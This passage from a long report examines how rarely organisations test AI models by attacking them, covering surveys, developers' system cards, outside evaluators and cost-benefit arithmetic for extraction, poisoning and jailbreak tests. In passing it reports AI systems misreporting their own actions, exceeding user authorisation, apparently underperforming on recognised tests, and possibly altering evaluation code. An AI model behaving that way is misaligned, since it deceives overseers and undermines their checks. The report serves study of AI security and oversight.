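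| August–October 2025 | World Economic Forum, with Accenture | 804 respondents in 92 countries | The same | Risk assessment | 64% yes |
| August–December 2025 | DSIT, UK government | UK businesses using, adopting or considering AI, from a random sample of 2,112 | Whether they have practices "to manage the risks from the use of AI technology" | AI-specific practice | 24% yes, 38% no but may add them, 31% no plans |
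| December 2025 | Kiteworks, a seller of data security | Education organisations, probably about 19 | Whether they have conducted AI red teaming | Attacking, at any time | 6% yes |
| January–February 2026 | HackerOne, a seller of AI red teaming | 303 security leaders at large organisations | What share of their AI systems they formally test | Security testing, including some monitoring | 66% test at least 61% of systems |
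| July 2026 | SANS Institute, a seller of training, with 14 sponsors | 536 security practitioners | Whether they use AI in red-team work | AI as a tool for attackers | 61% yes |

### Why the figures do not form a trend

The share of "yes" answers was 27% in 2019, 40% and 14% in 2024, and then 24%, 6% and 66% within a few months of each other. No real change in behaviour could produce that sequence. The share is higher when the respondents are security leaders at large companies, and lower when they are small businesses or when the question mentions attacks.

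The technology also changed. In 2019, O'Reilly's respondents were mostly building their own models, often to classify or predict. By 2024, ChatGPT was the product UK businesses named most often, at 38% of those using AI. A business that subscribes to ChatGPT counts as an AI adopter in the later surveys, but a question about model building would not have applied to it.

Only the World Economic Forum's two editions support a claim about change over time, and that claim concerns procedures for assessing tools. They provide some evidence that organisations have started to pay attention, but the Forum collected no figures on whether those organisations now test more models by attacking them.

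### How answers and retellings distort the rate

People tend to describe their own security favourably. DSIT's technical report acknowledges this bias and says that interviewers stress confidentiality to reduce it. None of these organisations asked respondents for a test report or other proof. A respondent who remembers a supplier's demonstration may in good faith call it a test.

DSIT's figures on ordinary security controls show how much a rate can fall when the survey question is stricter. In the 2025/26 survey, 24% of businesses reported technical controls in all five areas of Cyber Essentials, a government-backed security standard. Only 5% held the certificate, and 2% held the version that requires an external technical assessment. Many of the rest may have had good controls and seen no need for a certificate, so the drop doesn't measure how much businesses exaggerated. But the 24% is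 self-reported, as are all the rates for AI.

Some errors make surveys undercount testing. The person who answers for a large company may not know what its data scientists do. In the same DSIT survey, 18% of businesses did not know whether they held any of three common security certificates, although Ipsos had asked for the person most responsible for cyber security. In 2024, a tenth of the businesses without AI-specific practices said they had none because their general security practices already covered AI. These businesses count as a "no" even if their general practices include a thorough test.

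A company that sells testing benefits when testing looks rare, but it tends to survey people who already care about the subject, which makes testing look common. HackerOne found a fairly high rate of testing but presented it as alarming. It subtracted the 66% of organisations that test most of their systems from the 94% that run more AI systems than a year earlier, and called the result a 28-point "AI Security Gap". The subtraction has no clear meaning, because a company can belong to both groups. The web page for the full report, *The Expanding AI Attack Surface*, instead defines the gap as the organisations that test 60% or less of their systems, which are more than a third of respondents. Some of those organisations may test half of their systems.

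Journalists then misreported the figures. In HackerOne's release, 89% was the share of security leaders *within* the low-testing group who reported attacks or vulnerabilities. IT Brief New Zealand's *HackerOne warns of widening AI security & testing gap* (2026) reported instead that 89% of all organisations lacked comprehensive testing, although it also reported, correctly, that two-thirds test most of their systems. THE Journal's headline said that only 6% of student-facing *systems* were tested, but the survey had counted organisations. DSIT's main report also misdescribes a result from its own survey, stating that 38% of businesses plan to introduce practices for AI when they had answered that they "may" do so.

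### Extraction and poisoning

None of these surveys gives a rate for extraction or poisoning tests. A respondent who truthfully reports red teaming may have tried only to make a chatbot say something offensive. Stephens describes AI red teaming as a search for prompt injection, jailbreaks, misuse of tools and chains of exploits across connected systems, but does not mention copying the model or corrupting its training data. The free testing tools that OWASP reviewed have a similar emphasis. Extraction and poisoning tests are therefore probably much rarer than red teaming in general, though nobody has measured by how much.

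The closest figures to a rate of poisoning tests come from Kiteworks' survey. According to THE Journal, 78% of organisations in it could not validate data before training and 77% could not trace where their training data came from. A team needs both abilities before it can look for poisoned records. But an organisation that can validate data has not necessarily planted test records and measured their effect, so the 78% figure does not imply that the other 22% test for poisoning. It is also unclear how many of the 225 respondents worked for organisations that train models.

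There is no comparable figure for model extraction. A survey could ask whether a company limits the number of queries each customer can make, or whether it has estimated what a copy of its model would cost a rival, but the published results include neither question.

### The range the evidence allows

Among UK businesses that use AI or are considering it, probably a few per cent at most test a model by attacking it before release. When DSIT asked businesses in 2024 to describe their AI security practices, they rarely, if ever, mentioned testing a model. The share is very unlikely to be much more than a quarter, because only 24% have any security practice specific to AI, or 31% if every business that did not know has one. A few businesses might test models as part of their general security work and so have answered no. Many of the businesses that do not test models only use ones that someone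 else has built.

The range is far wider for large companies with someone in charge of AI security. HackerOne's 66% is a reasonable upper limit for the share that attack most of their own systems before release. The only direct figure to compare it with is HiddenLayer's 14%, which is older and comes from a different population. The true rate may well be in the lower part of that range, because the 66% probably includes companies that test only after release or rely mainly on scanning and monitoring. Neither estimate applies to the few companies that build the largest models. Those companies publish accounts of their own testing.

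More surveys of the same type would not narrow these ranges much. In DSIT's 2024 sample, about 20 of the 239 AI users had developed a machine-learning system in-house. If that proportion holds for the 21% of UK businesses that have adopted AI tools, a random sample of 2,112 businesses would include only about 37 that had developed their own machine-learning system. A rate based on 37 answers could be wrong by 16 points in either direction. A more useful survey would sample companies known to train or adapt models. It would ask each company which attacks someone had tried on the last model it released, and whether that happened before customers had access.

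## What the leading AI developers test and publish

The companies that build the largest language models describe their testing mostly in *system cards*, documents that accompany a new model. The published results mainly cover what a model might help people do and whether it stays within its instructions, with far less on whether someone could copy the model or corrupt its training data.

### The published tests

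The table compares four developers. Misuse here means using a model to cause harm, for example by writing malware. The table draws on Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), and Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares seven companies. It also draws on two commentaries on system cards by Zvi Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The last two rows describe older practice, since Gemini 3 Pro predates Gemini 4 and the comparison covering DeepSeek dates from July 2025.

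| Model | Prompt injection | Misuse | Extraction | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Tested on the preceding model | In one biology exercise, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model | Defences that cut distillers' data by 90–99% on the live service | No test in Help Net Security's account |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Tested on the preceding model | Reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and "High" for biology and chemistry | Stronger defences against distillation | Listed as a threat, with the AI itself as the attacker |
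| Gemini 3 Pro | Not a risk area in Google's framework | Risk areas include weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation | Not a risk area in the framework | Not a risk area in the framework |
| DeepSeek R1 | Outside the comparison's scope | No biological or chemical tests reported | Does not apply, because the weights are public | Outside the comparison's scope |

A developer may have run a test without publishing the result, as DeepSeek may have done with R1 and chemical weapons. A developer that scans web text for poisoned data has a good reason to keep its method secret, since attackers could adapt to it. Published passes are also limited evidence. In a September correction to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

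The figures for misuse are the most detailed. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 20 against GPT-6 Astra would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, so the true figure could be much lower. The later GPT-6.2 Astra was less resistant to jailbreaks than its predecessor, and OpenAI adjusted what the model refuses.

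Leading AI developers also use large amounts of computing power for testing. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of chip time, or about 80 years on a single chip, to search automatically for jailbreaks that work on many different requests.

Developers publish less on prompt injection. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5, had the best result yet on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra has a section on prompt injection in a chapter of about four pages that also covers jailbreaks. Two other chapters, about 50 pages together, cover whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect it when it does not. No heading in the card's first nine chapters concerns extraction or data poisoning.

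Anthropic's figure on extraction describes defences on the live service. A test before release would estimate the cost of copying the model, which this figure does not measure.

OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 describes an unusual poisoning threat from the company's own models. OpenAI now uses them for research, and the card warns that a model could generate unsuitable training data or alter evaluation code. Such work might look ordinary and pass both automated checks and human review. In September, OpenAI recommended that developers clean their training data with AI agents and manual review, mainly to stop models from learning to cheat on their training tasks, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The same checks might catch crude poisoning attempts by outsiders.

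### How outside testing works

Developers usually invite outsiders to test a model shortly before its release. The nonprofit evaluator METR, Frontier Design and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model underlying Fable 5.2. Help Net Security does not report how long their tests lasted, and a clean result is hard to interpret without that information. The version tested also matters, and according to Mowshowitz, METR received an early version that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released.

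Outside results do not always agree with the developer's. OpenAI's own biology tests found little progress between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, while Sequitur Research found large improvements and SecureBio found both gains and losses. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and did worse than it could have. The groups may instead have set different tasks, and the scores cannot settle the question. The suspicion is still reasonable, because OpenAI saw more signs that this model could tell when it was being evaluated. Anthropic reports the same trend for Fable 5.2 and says it makes behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

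Government testers depend on developers for access too. The AISI has tested leading models for three years, and in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) it says it wants to develop good practice with companies, not impose requirements on them. In July 2025 its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, and used it to study the system's architecture. CAISI later attacked the product, which customers were already using, and found new vulnerabilities. The early access probably helped. Outside evaluators and OpenAI worked together to identify and fix such flaws in real time, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025).

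Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for each flaw they report, also mostly operate after release. They attract people a developer would not have thought to hire, but they require agreement on what counts as a flaw, which can be difficult with language models. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker announced a jailbreak shortly after Anthropic launched Fable 5, and that Anthropic replied that it was not a real one.

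In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced a newer arrangement that places researchers from METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce inside the company. They can receive source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for dangerous behaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed, and in 2027 Transluce plans to study how OpenAI uses its test results in release decisions. These researchers will see far more than an outsider with an account could, and over a longer period. But none of the announced topics is extraction, and they cover poisoning only to the extent that training data might teach a model to misbehave.

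### Government access before release in the United States

In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare reports that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, including Fable 5, which had been out for three days. It let them return on July 1. Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the government acted after someone told it about a jailbreak, although it was common knowledge that experts could jailbreak any model with enough effort. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice.

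Very little is public about the tests themselves. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that GPT-6 Astra had gone through the voluntary government review and that officials had not asked for changes to its safety measures, according to Yeni Safak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws*. Officials may have tested the model hard and found nothing serious, or they may hardly have tested it. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so customers cannot treat a completed review as evidence that a model resists any particular attack.

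### OpenAI's reviews at each stage

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, divides a model's life into three stages. In the research stage, the company trains and tests the model in isolated environments without live internet access. Employees then use it for practical work, and finally the public gets access. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. Early on, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, and it has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Later it relies more on the model's behaviour and on controls in the product.

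OpenAI has also introduced *safety cases*, structured arguments from evidence that a system's risks are acceptable, which are standard in aviation and nuclear power. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which the company published in September, calls them "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they would be hard to make as rigorous for AI. Safety cases could improve security testing because a company has to state which claims its evidence supports. For example, it would need an extraction test to support a claim that nobody can copy its model for less than a given sum. But the September guidelines were about keeping models under control during training, and a company can write a thorough safety case for that without considering poisoned web pages or rivals trying to copy the model.

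OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra this autumn because of its internal tests. As Mowshowitz recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI found that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more inclined to go beyond what users had authorised. Altman said that the model would not have been good for users. The cancellation is therefore weaker evidence that OpenAI would hold back a model over a security flaw, since a model that is easy to copy may still work well for users. The reviewers' independence is also uncertain, because OpenAI writes that its Safety Advisory Group and a committee of its foundation's board "may" review and oversee its decisions, which leaves open how often they do.

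### Publishing results or withholding them

Developers have good reasons to delay publishing some details or to withhold them. Anyone can use a working jailbreak as soon as it is public, distillers could evade a detector if they knew which signals it used, and companies have trade secrets to protect. OpenAI's principles for outside assessors therefore include time to fix problems before publication, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

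Publishing security test results lets customers compare models, alerts other developers that may have the same weakness, and allows outsiders to find mistakes in the tests. It also makes skipping a test more awkward. In spring 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, and Fortune (2025) could report this as a broken promise only because Google had publicly committed to such reports. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed twelve companies' safety policies against 65 criteria, notes that new legislation increasingly uses these voluntary policies to hold companies to account.

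Most of what customers need to know is of little use to attackers, so the two sides conflict less than they seem to. A developer can publish its test record without the successful prompts, and should include the limit it set beforehand. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's biology results rose without reaching the next risk threshold, and complains that readers could not tell what result would have reached it. The cost of copying a model is harder to publish safely, since a low figure would encourage rivals to try. But a developer could publish the figure after making copying more expensive, much as the researchers who stole the final layer of OpenAI's models waited to publish until the interfaces had changed.

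Under its agreement with Apollo, OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removal affects its conclusions, as Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. This is much better than saying nothing, because readers will know that something is missing. They will still have to trust Apollo on the evidence, and Apollo will have seen only part of it. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also limits Apollo to agreed models, periods and questions and chooses which employees it can talk to. Mowshowitz argues that these terms fall short of Altman's promise in September that outside evaluators would have the same access as employees.

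### What this means for ordinary firms

These few companies have far more money and staff than other firms, and governments watch them closely, so their practice is almost no guide to how often other firms test. Customers may put some pressure on these companies' suppliers and competitors to test. An analyst at the Futurum Group told CIO Dive that large enterprises already favour vendors that can demonstrate red teaming before release, though he gave no figures.

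A firm that builds a product on Claude or ChatGPT benefits from the developer's tests, since it could not afford a comparable search for jailbreaks. But the results may not hold in its own product. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, and that safety instructions in the system prompt of Anthropic's chat service reduced the problem. A firm that connects to the model directly writes its own instructions, so it could get more of these answers. It may also give the model documents and tools that the developer never tested, each of which is a new route for prompt injection. If the firm trains the model further on its own data, it also has to check that data for poisoning.

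A language model's system card doesn't help the company that sells fraud scores. The company trained its classifier on its own payment records, so the card contains no evidence about how much it would cost to copy the classifier or how many planted purchases would corrupt it.

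## Why teams skip the tests and whether they are right to

Most developers who discussed security with researchers had never considered testing a model by attacking it. Many did not know the attacks existed, and others assumed that a colleague or supplier was dealing with them. Why they skipped the tests is therefore a separate question from whether skipping them does harm.

### What 28 organisations told Microsoft

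Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft (2020) interviewed 28 organisations, 18 of which had more than 1,000 employees, for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*. At each one, they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person. Twenty-two organisations said they did not secure their machine-learning systems, three said they did, and three government bodies gave no satisfactory answer.

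The paper's introduction says instead that 25 of the 28 organisations lacked the right tools to secure their systems. The paper does not explain the difference, but the introduction probably adds the three government bodies to the 22 organisations that answered no. It could also be an error, since the paper's counts of organisations by industry and by most feared attack each add up to 29 rather than 28. The share hardly changes, because 22 of 25 is 88% and 25 of 28 is 89%. A bigger problem is that the paper treats not securing a model and lacking the tools to do so as the same answer. Neither figure measures how many organisations test their models, since an organisation could test a model and still have no means of defending it.

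All 28 organisations considered the security of AI important, but only six were ready to assign staff to it and only five had a working knowledge of attacks on models. Ten chose poisoning as the attack that would hurt them most, six chose model stealing and two chose adversarial examples. One security analyst worried more about targeted phishing emails and malware, and said attacks on models looked "futuristic".

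Many analysts also expected popular free libraries for building models, such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, to be secure against these attacks. One organisation that rented its models from a cloud provider expected the provider to have made them robust. It would be reasonable to trust a library's developers to fix ordinary bugs in its code, but they cannot know whether the records a user supplies are poisoned, or how many queries the user's customers should be allowed.

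### What stopped 21 practitioners

To look for the causes, Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers recruited through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. The advertisement did not mention security, so it did not mainly attract people who already cared about it. Nearly half of the participants had never heard of attacks on models. Only one had evaluated a model for such attacks before release, and none monitored deployed models for them.

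Participants had had little chance to learn about attacks on models. Their employers' mandatory security courses covered passwords and phishing, and nobody had come across the subject in an online course. Three had encountered it at university, and each could name a threat but not describe a defence. Others had heard of it by chance, for instance in a podcast about fooling image recognition.

Responsibility was also unclear. Several participants said nobody was in charge of protecting the models, and others said it was the job of web developers, the security staff or the company's owner. Those people may have known even less about the attacks than the participants did.

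The teams that would have to cooperate rarely spoke to each other. A data scientist in banking had never worked on a project with the information security team. Some participants who trained models did not know how colleagues had collected the data, and an engineer who collected data did not know what data the models needed. This separation makes poisoning especially hard to notice, because one team receives the false records and another is using the model when it fails.

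Even people who liked the idea of defending their models expected other priorities to come first. One said that project schedules were too short to leave time or energy for it. Another, who worked for a defence contractor, estimated that a company would need three or four specialists, costing millions of dollars a year in total. A third said that a bank would refuse any loss of accuracy because errors cost it money. Kakkad and colleagues found the same worry about accuracy in a group of 12 security and machine-learning professionals, about two-thirds of whom expected security measures to affect it.

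These objections apply much more to defences than to tests. A test takes time, but it does not change the model, so it cannot reduce the model's accuracy. Testing also does not require a permanent team of specialists.

The last obstacle was that practitioners did not know what tools were available. None of Mink and colleagues' participants knew of any ready-made ones, and many wanted defences built into the libraries they already used. Free tools for attacking models, which teams could have used for testing, did exist. Kumar and colleagues had named three of them in 2020, including the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox.

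Some participants thought they were safe because they misunderstood the attacks. One worked for a company that offered its models through an API, so any customer could have tried adversarial examples, but the participant believed an attacker would first have to break into the company's internal systems. Another came closer to a real test by offering colleagues a treat if they could break a new model with any input they liked. This finds inputs the developers forgot about, but is unlikely to find an attack that requires a systematic search.

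### How far the small studies generalise

Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2021) recruited differently and found much the same. For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, they interviewed 15 people at European companies with fewer than 200 employees and asked them to draw their systems. Of the 14 who filled in a questionnaire, 13 said their company's checklist for models included performance and six said it included security. The interviewees did well on a test of general machine-learning knowledge but knew few of the attacks. Two multinational companies declined to take part after internal risk assessments, so the study does not show whether large companies do better.

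Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021), in *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*, used an online questionnaire instead of interviews. Awareness of attacks and defences was fairly low. It rose with years of experience in machine learning but not with level of academic education. This fits the accounts of courses that left the subject out. Later papers give different numbers of participants, 72 in Kakkad and colleagues and 83 in *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022).

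A small sample is likely to reveal a common cause, but it gives only a rough estimate of how common that cause is. Suppose that a fifth of all practitioners work where nobody is responsible for a model's security. A random sample of 21 practitioners would have about a 99% chance (1 − 0.8²¹) of including at least one of them. But if one person in such a sample has tested a model, the true share who have done so could be anywhere from 0.1% to 24%.

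None of these samples was random, and Mink and colleagues warn against generalising from theirs. Freelancers may leave a project before its release and so see less testing and monitoring than permanent staff do. Kumar and colleagues' sample probably has the opposite bias, because it included no start-ups and most of its organisations worked in fields such as cybersecurity, finance and health care, where one would expect more protection than average. The studies found the same ignorance of the attacks despite having such different participants, and this agreement is better evidence than any one of their percentages.

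The findings are also getting old. All of them date from 2023 or earlier, except those in Kakkad and colleagues' 2026 paper, which drew some of its participants from a 2023 conference. Most participants worked on models that predict or classify. A team that builds a product on another company's language model may have different reasons for skipping tests, such as trusting the tests its developer has already run. The organisation that relied on its cloud provider reasoned this way.

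### The argument against robust models

Teams that skip these tests out of ignorance could still be right to skip them. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) make the best argument that most companies can live with vulnerable models. They call a model robust if an outsider cannot reliably make it behave as he wants. Developers usually try to make models robust by including adversarial examples in training. Citing work from 2018, Raff and colleagues estimate that this takes 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. Robust models also tend to make more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

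Their calculation compares the two kinds of mistake. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs cₙ and a successful attack costs cₐ. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack succeeds against the ordinary model, and that the robust model errs on attacks only as often as on other inputs. Leaving aside the cost of training, the two models are equally good when

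cₐ · p · (A − z) = cₙ · (1 − p) · z

The left side is the loss from attacks that the robust model avoids, and the right side is the loss from the additional errors it makes on ordinary inputs. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the equation reduces to z = A · p. In Raff and colleagues' example, the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, so a robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using. If only one input in 10,000 is an attack, the robust model's accuracy has to be within a hundredth of a percentage point of the ordinary model's, which rules out almost any robust model.

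The result depends heavily on the costs of a successful attack and an ordinary error, which Raff and colleagues accept can differ by orders of magnitude. An ordinary borrower who should not have received a loan may still pay it back, while a fraudster will have moved the money abroad. If a successful attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary error, the acceptable loss of accuracy at one attack in 10,000 rises to about 0.94 points. When they add the cost of robust training, they compare this one-off expense with the saving on a single prediction. The formula therefore understates the value of robust training for a busy service, since a company that scores ten million payments a year can spread the expense over all of them.

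Raff and colleagues recommend changing the system around the model instead. A company can require a credit card to open an account, or retrain the model every quarter so that attacks prepared on the old version stop working. It can attach a digital signature to each training record and its label, which reveals later tampering. It can also have experts check a random sample of the model's decisions to estimate an upper limit on how common attacks are. If they check 3,000 payments and find no attacks, attacks probably make up less than 0.1% of all payments.

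One of their cases shows why this can be the better remedy. Fraudsters in China used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a government facial-recognition check, and obtained $77 million with false invoices. Raff and colleagues would have required people to register in person for a cryptographic key. This would have protected the payments better than a more robust face recogniser, and probably at a lower cost.

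Raff and colleagues are less convincing when they dismiss extraction and poisoning. They used their own judgement to rate how likely each type of attack was against an average company. They consider evasion realistic for attackers with limited knowledge, but put the probability of poisoning at about zero. They also doubt that anyone would steal a model instead of building one, because the copy would always lag behind the original. But the distillation campaigns Anthropic reported suggest that at least some competitors find copying worthwhile.

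In a poisoning attack, a fraudster's correctly labelled purchase would receive a valid signature like any other record. Raff and colleagues also suggest that an attacker who has to alter a lot of data would do better to put the effort elsewhere. That is sensible, but the experiments with 250 poisoned documents showed that some attacks need very little data.

Raff and colleagues favour testing more than their paper's title suggests. They exempt governments, banks and companies that supply models to others from their general advice, and tell these organisations to list the plausible attacks on each model. The company that sells fraud scores should worry, because it supplies a model to others and works in a field where attackers can expect a high reward. Raff and colleagues also conclude that more thorough red teaming and changes to the system could have been enough, without a robust model,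 in most of the cases they studied.

### What outsiders can reach

How often the attacks are possible depends on what companies let third parties access. Grosse and colleagues asked about this in a survey of 271 practitioners that ran from April to July 2023.

| What third parties could do | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Access the training data | 6.6% |
| Access the model itself | 7.7% |
| Send queries to the model | 39.5% |
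| Send queries and see the outputs | 35.3% |
| Send an unlimited number of queries | about 16% |
| None of these | 25.1% |

These figures support Raff and colleagues on direct tampering with training data, which few outsiders could attempt, but count against them on extraction, because outsiders could query more than a third of the models and see the results. Skipping an extraction test looks reasonable for the quarter of models that were completely closed to third parties, provided that the respondents were right about who had access.

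Both headline shares probably understate the exposure. Grosse and colleagues grouped clients with employees as insiders and counted only access by third parties in general. A model sold only to account holders could therefore count as closed, even though a rival could open a shop's account with the fraud company. The figure for training data covers the finished dataset, not its sources. At least 42% of respondents who kept their training data closed had taken some of it from public sources, where an outsider could have planted records. Almost half of all respondents also fine-tuned models made by third parties, which could already contain a backdoor.

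Access to a model is necessary for an attack but not sufficient. Many published extraction attacks need between 100 and 100,000 queries, and only about 12% of respondents set a limit in that range. More of them allowed fewer than 100 queries, which would stop most such attacks, or set no limit. The survey left out people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so its percentages do not apply to companies that only subscribe to a language model.

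### The attacks that people have noticed

Reports of actual attacks are scarce. For *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse and colleagues asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems, and 24 (17.3%) said yes. Of these 24, only five described an attack on machine learning, while six described data breaches, four described other security problems such as the theft of computing power, and nine gave too little detail to classify.

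Three of the five were cases of evasion. In one, job applicants had worked out how to get favourable results from a recruitment system. The other two were recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, which the respondents doubted anyone had caused on purpose. The remaining two cases were poisoning. One reply was vague, but the other described employees of a partner company, hired to label training data, who felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. No respondent described an extraction attack.

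Some attacks on machine-learning systems are also publicly known. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, and within 24 hours users had taught it to write abusive messages. Mink and colleagues cite a case in which attackers poisoned the malware detection of VirusTotal, a service that checks suspicious files, so that it classified harmless files as malware. In their interviews, Bieringer and colleagues found evidence of partly automated fraud against machine-learning systems.

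Raff and colleagues reviewed eight supposedly real-world cases and found that several were academic demonstrations with no plausible criminal behind them, which is a fair criticism of the literature. But they left out attacks carried out without machine learning, such as the one on Tay, so their review is weak evidence of how often crude attacks occur. A company loses just as much money to an attacker who works by trial and error as to one who uses machine learning.

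Few reports would be reassuring if companies were likely to notice an attack. Suppose a company initially believes there is a 20% chance that someone has attacked its model, and then learns that nobody has reported anything. If it would notice 90% of attacks, the chance falls to

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4%

If it would notice only 5% of attacks, the same calculation gives 19.2%, so having noticed none is almost no evidence that none happened. None of the practitioners Mink and colleagues interviewed monitored their models for attacks, so their employers are much closer to this second case.

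How strongly a lack of reports suggests that attacks are rare depends on the kind of attack. A successful fraud eventually leads to a complaint from the cardholder, although the bank may record it as an ordinary fraud and never investigate how the payment got past the classifier. A poisoned model may look like one that has gone out of date. A successful extraction leaves the original model working normally and may cause no visible loss, so a lack of reports is weakest as evidence there. People who look for attacks sometimes find them, as researchers did among the phishing detector's uncertain samples. Poor monitoring leaves the frequency of attacks unknown, but it is not evidence that they are common.

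### When a test pays for itself

A company can still decide whether to test without knowing that frequency exactly. A test saves money only if the model has a weakness, the test finds it, and someone would otherwise have exploited it. Call the probabilities of these three things w, d and q. Let L be the loss from a successful attack, r the share of that loss that a fix would prevent, F the cost of the fix and T the cost of the test. The expected gain is then

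gain = w · d · (q · r · L − F) − T

If the part in brackets is negative, the fix costs more than it saves, so the company would leave the weakness alone and would have spent T for nothing.

Take an extraction test on the fraud classifier. Suppose it costs €15,000, mostly for a month of an engineer's time. There is a 50% chance that a rival could make a useful copy, and an 80% chance that the test would reveal this. A copy would cost the company €1 million in lost customers. Returning less detailed scores and limiting queries would cost €5,000 and prevent 80% of the loss. The test breaks even when

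q = (T / (w · d) + F) / (r · L) = (37,500 + 5,000) / 800,000 ≈ 5.3%

The company therefore only has to judge whether the chance of a rival exploiting the weakness is higher than about one in 19. The table compares this case with other invented ones. The automated test costs €2,000 and finds half as many weaknesses. The sales forecast is an internal model that nobody outside the company can query.

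| Model and test | Chance that someone exploits the weakness | Loss if they do | Expected gain from the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud classifier, full test | 10% | €1,000,000 | €15,000 |
| Fraud classifier, full test | 2% | €1,000,000 | −€10,600 |
| Fraud classifier, automated test | 2% | €1,000,000 | €200 |
| Internal sales forecast, full test | 0.1% | €100,000 | −€15,000 |

Skipping the full test is right for the sales forecast, and for the fraud classifier if rivals have little interest in it. Even then, a cheap automated test can be worth its cost, although a €200 margin is too small to rely on when all the inputs are guesses. A company needs at least a short threat model to tell these cases apart, and writing one may take only an afternoon. The practitioner who thought that attackers needed access to internal systems would have grouped the company's public API with the sales forecast.

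The formula includes only the company's own losses. If a fraudster uses a copy of the classifier to prepare stolen-card payments, shops and cardholders will bear some of the losses. A company that ignores those losses will test too little from society's point of view, even if its own calculation is correct. The formula also leaves out the value of a clean result, which may help win a customer who asks for evidence of testing.

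### Testing first, robust training later

Robust training is a much larger commitment than a test because it raises the risk of error in every decision the model makes. Suppose the fraud classifier scores ten million payments a year and is 99% accurate, and that a version robust to evasion would be 98.5% accurate. At €2 for each ordinary error, the 50,000 extra errors would cost €100,000 a year. Suppose fraudsters also send 1,000 disguised payments a year, and each one that succeeds costs €80. Under Raff and colleagues' assumptions, the robust version would prevent about €79,000 of those losses. The company would be €21,000 a year worse off, before paying for the training.

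That result could easily change with the number of attacks and their success rate. If fraudsters sent 2,000 disguised payments, the robust version would save about €158,000 and might be worth its training cost. If only a third of the 1,000 attempts worked against the ordinary model, the robust version would save about €25,000. This lower success rate is realistic, since Raff and colleagues cite experiments in which attackers with imperfect knowledge of the target succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers who knew everything about it.

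An evasion test can estimate how often such attempts succeed, and checks on a random sample of payments can put an upper limit on how common they are. A company needs both numbers to tell whether robust training would save or lose money, so the expense of that training is a poor reason to skip the test. The results may also point to a cheaper remedy, such as a second check on payments just below the blocking threshold. Raff and colleagues similarly recommend that the organisations they consider most at risk assess all their models first, then make only the most exposed ones robust.

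## How model security review compares with software security

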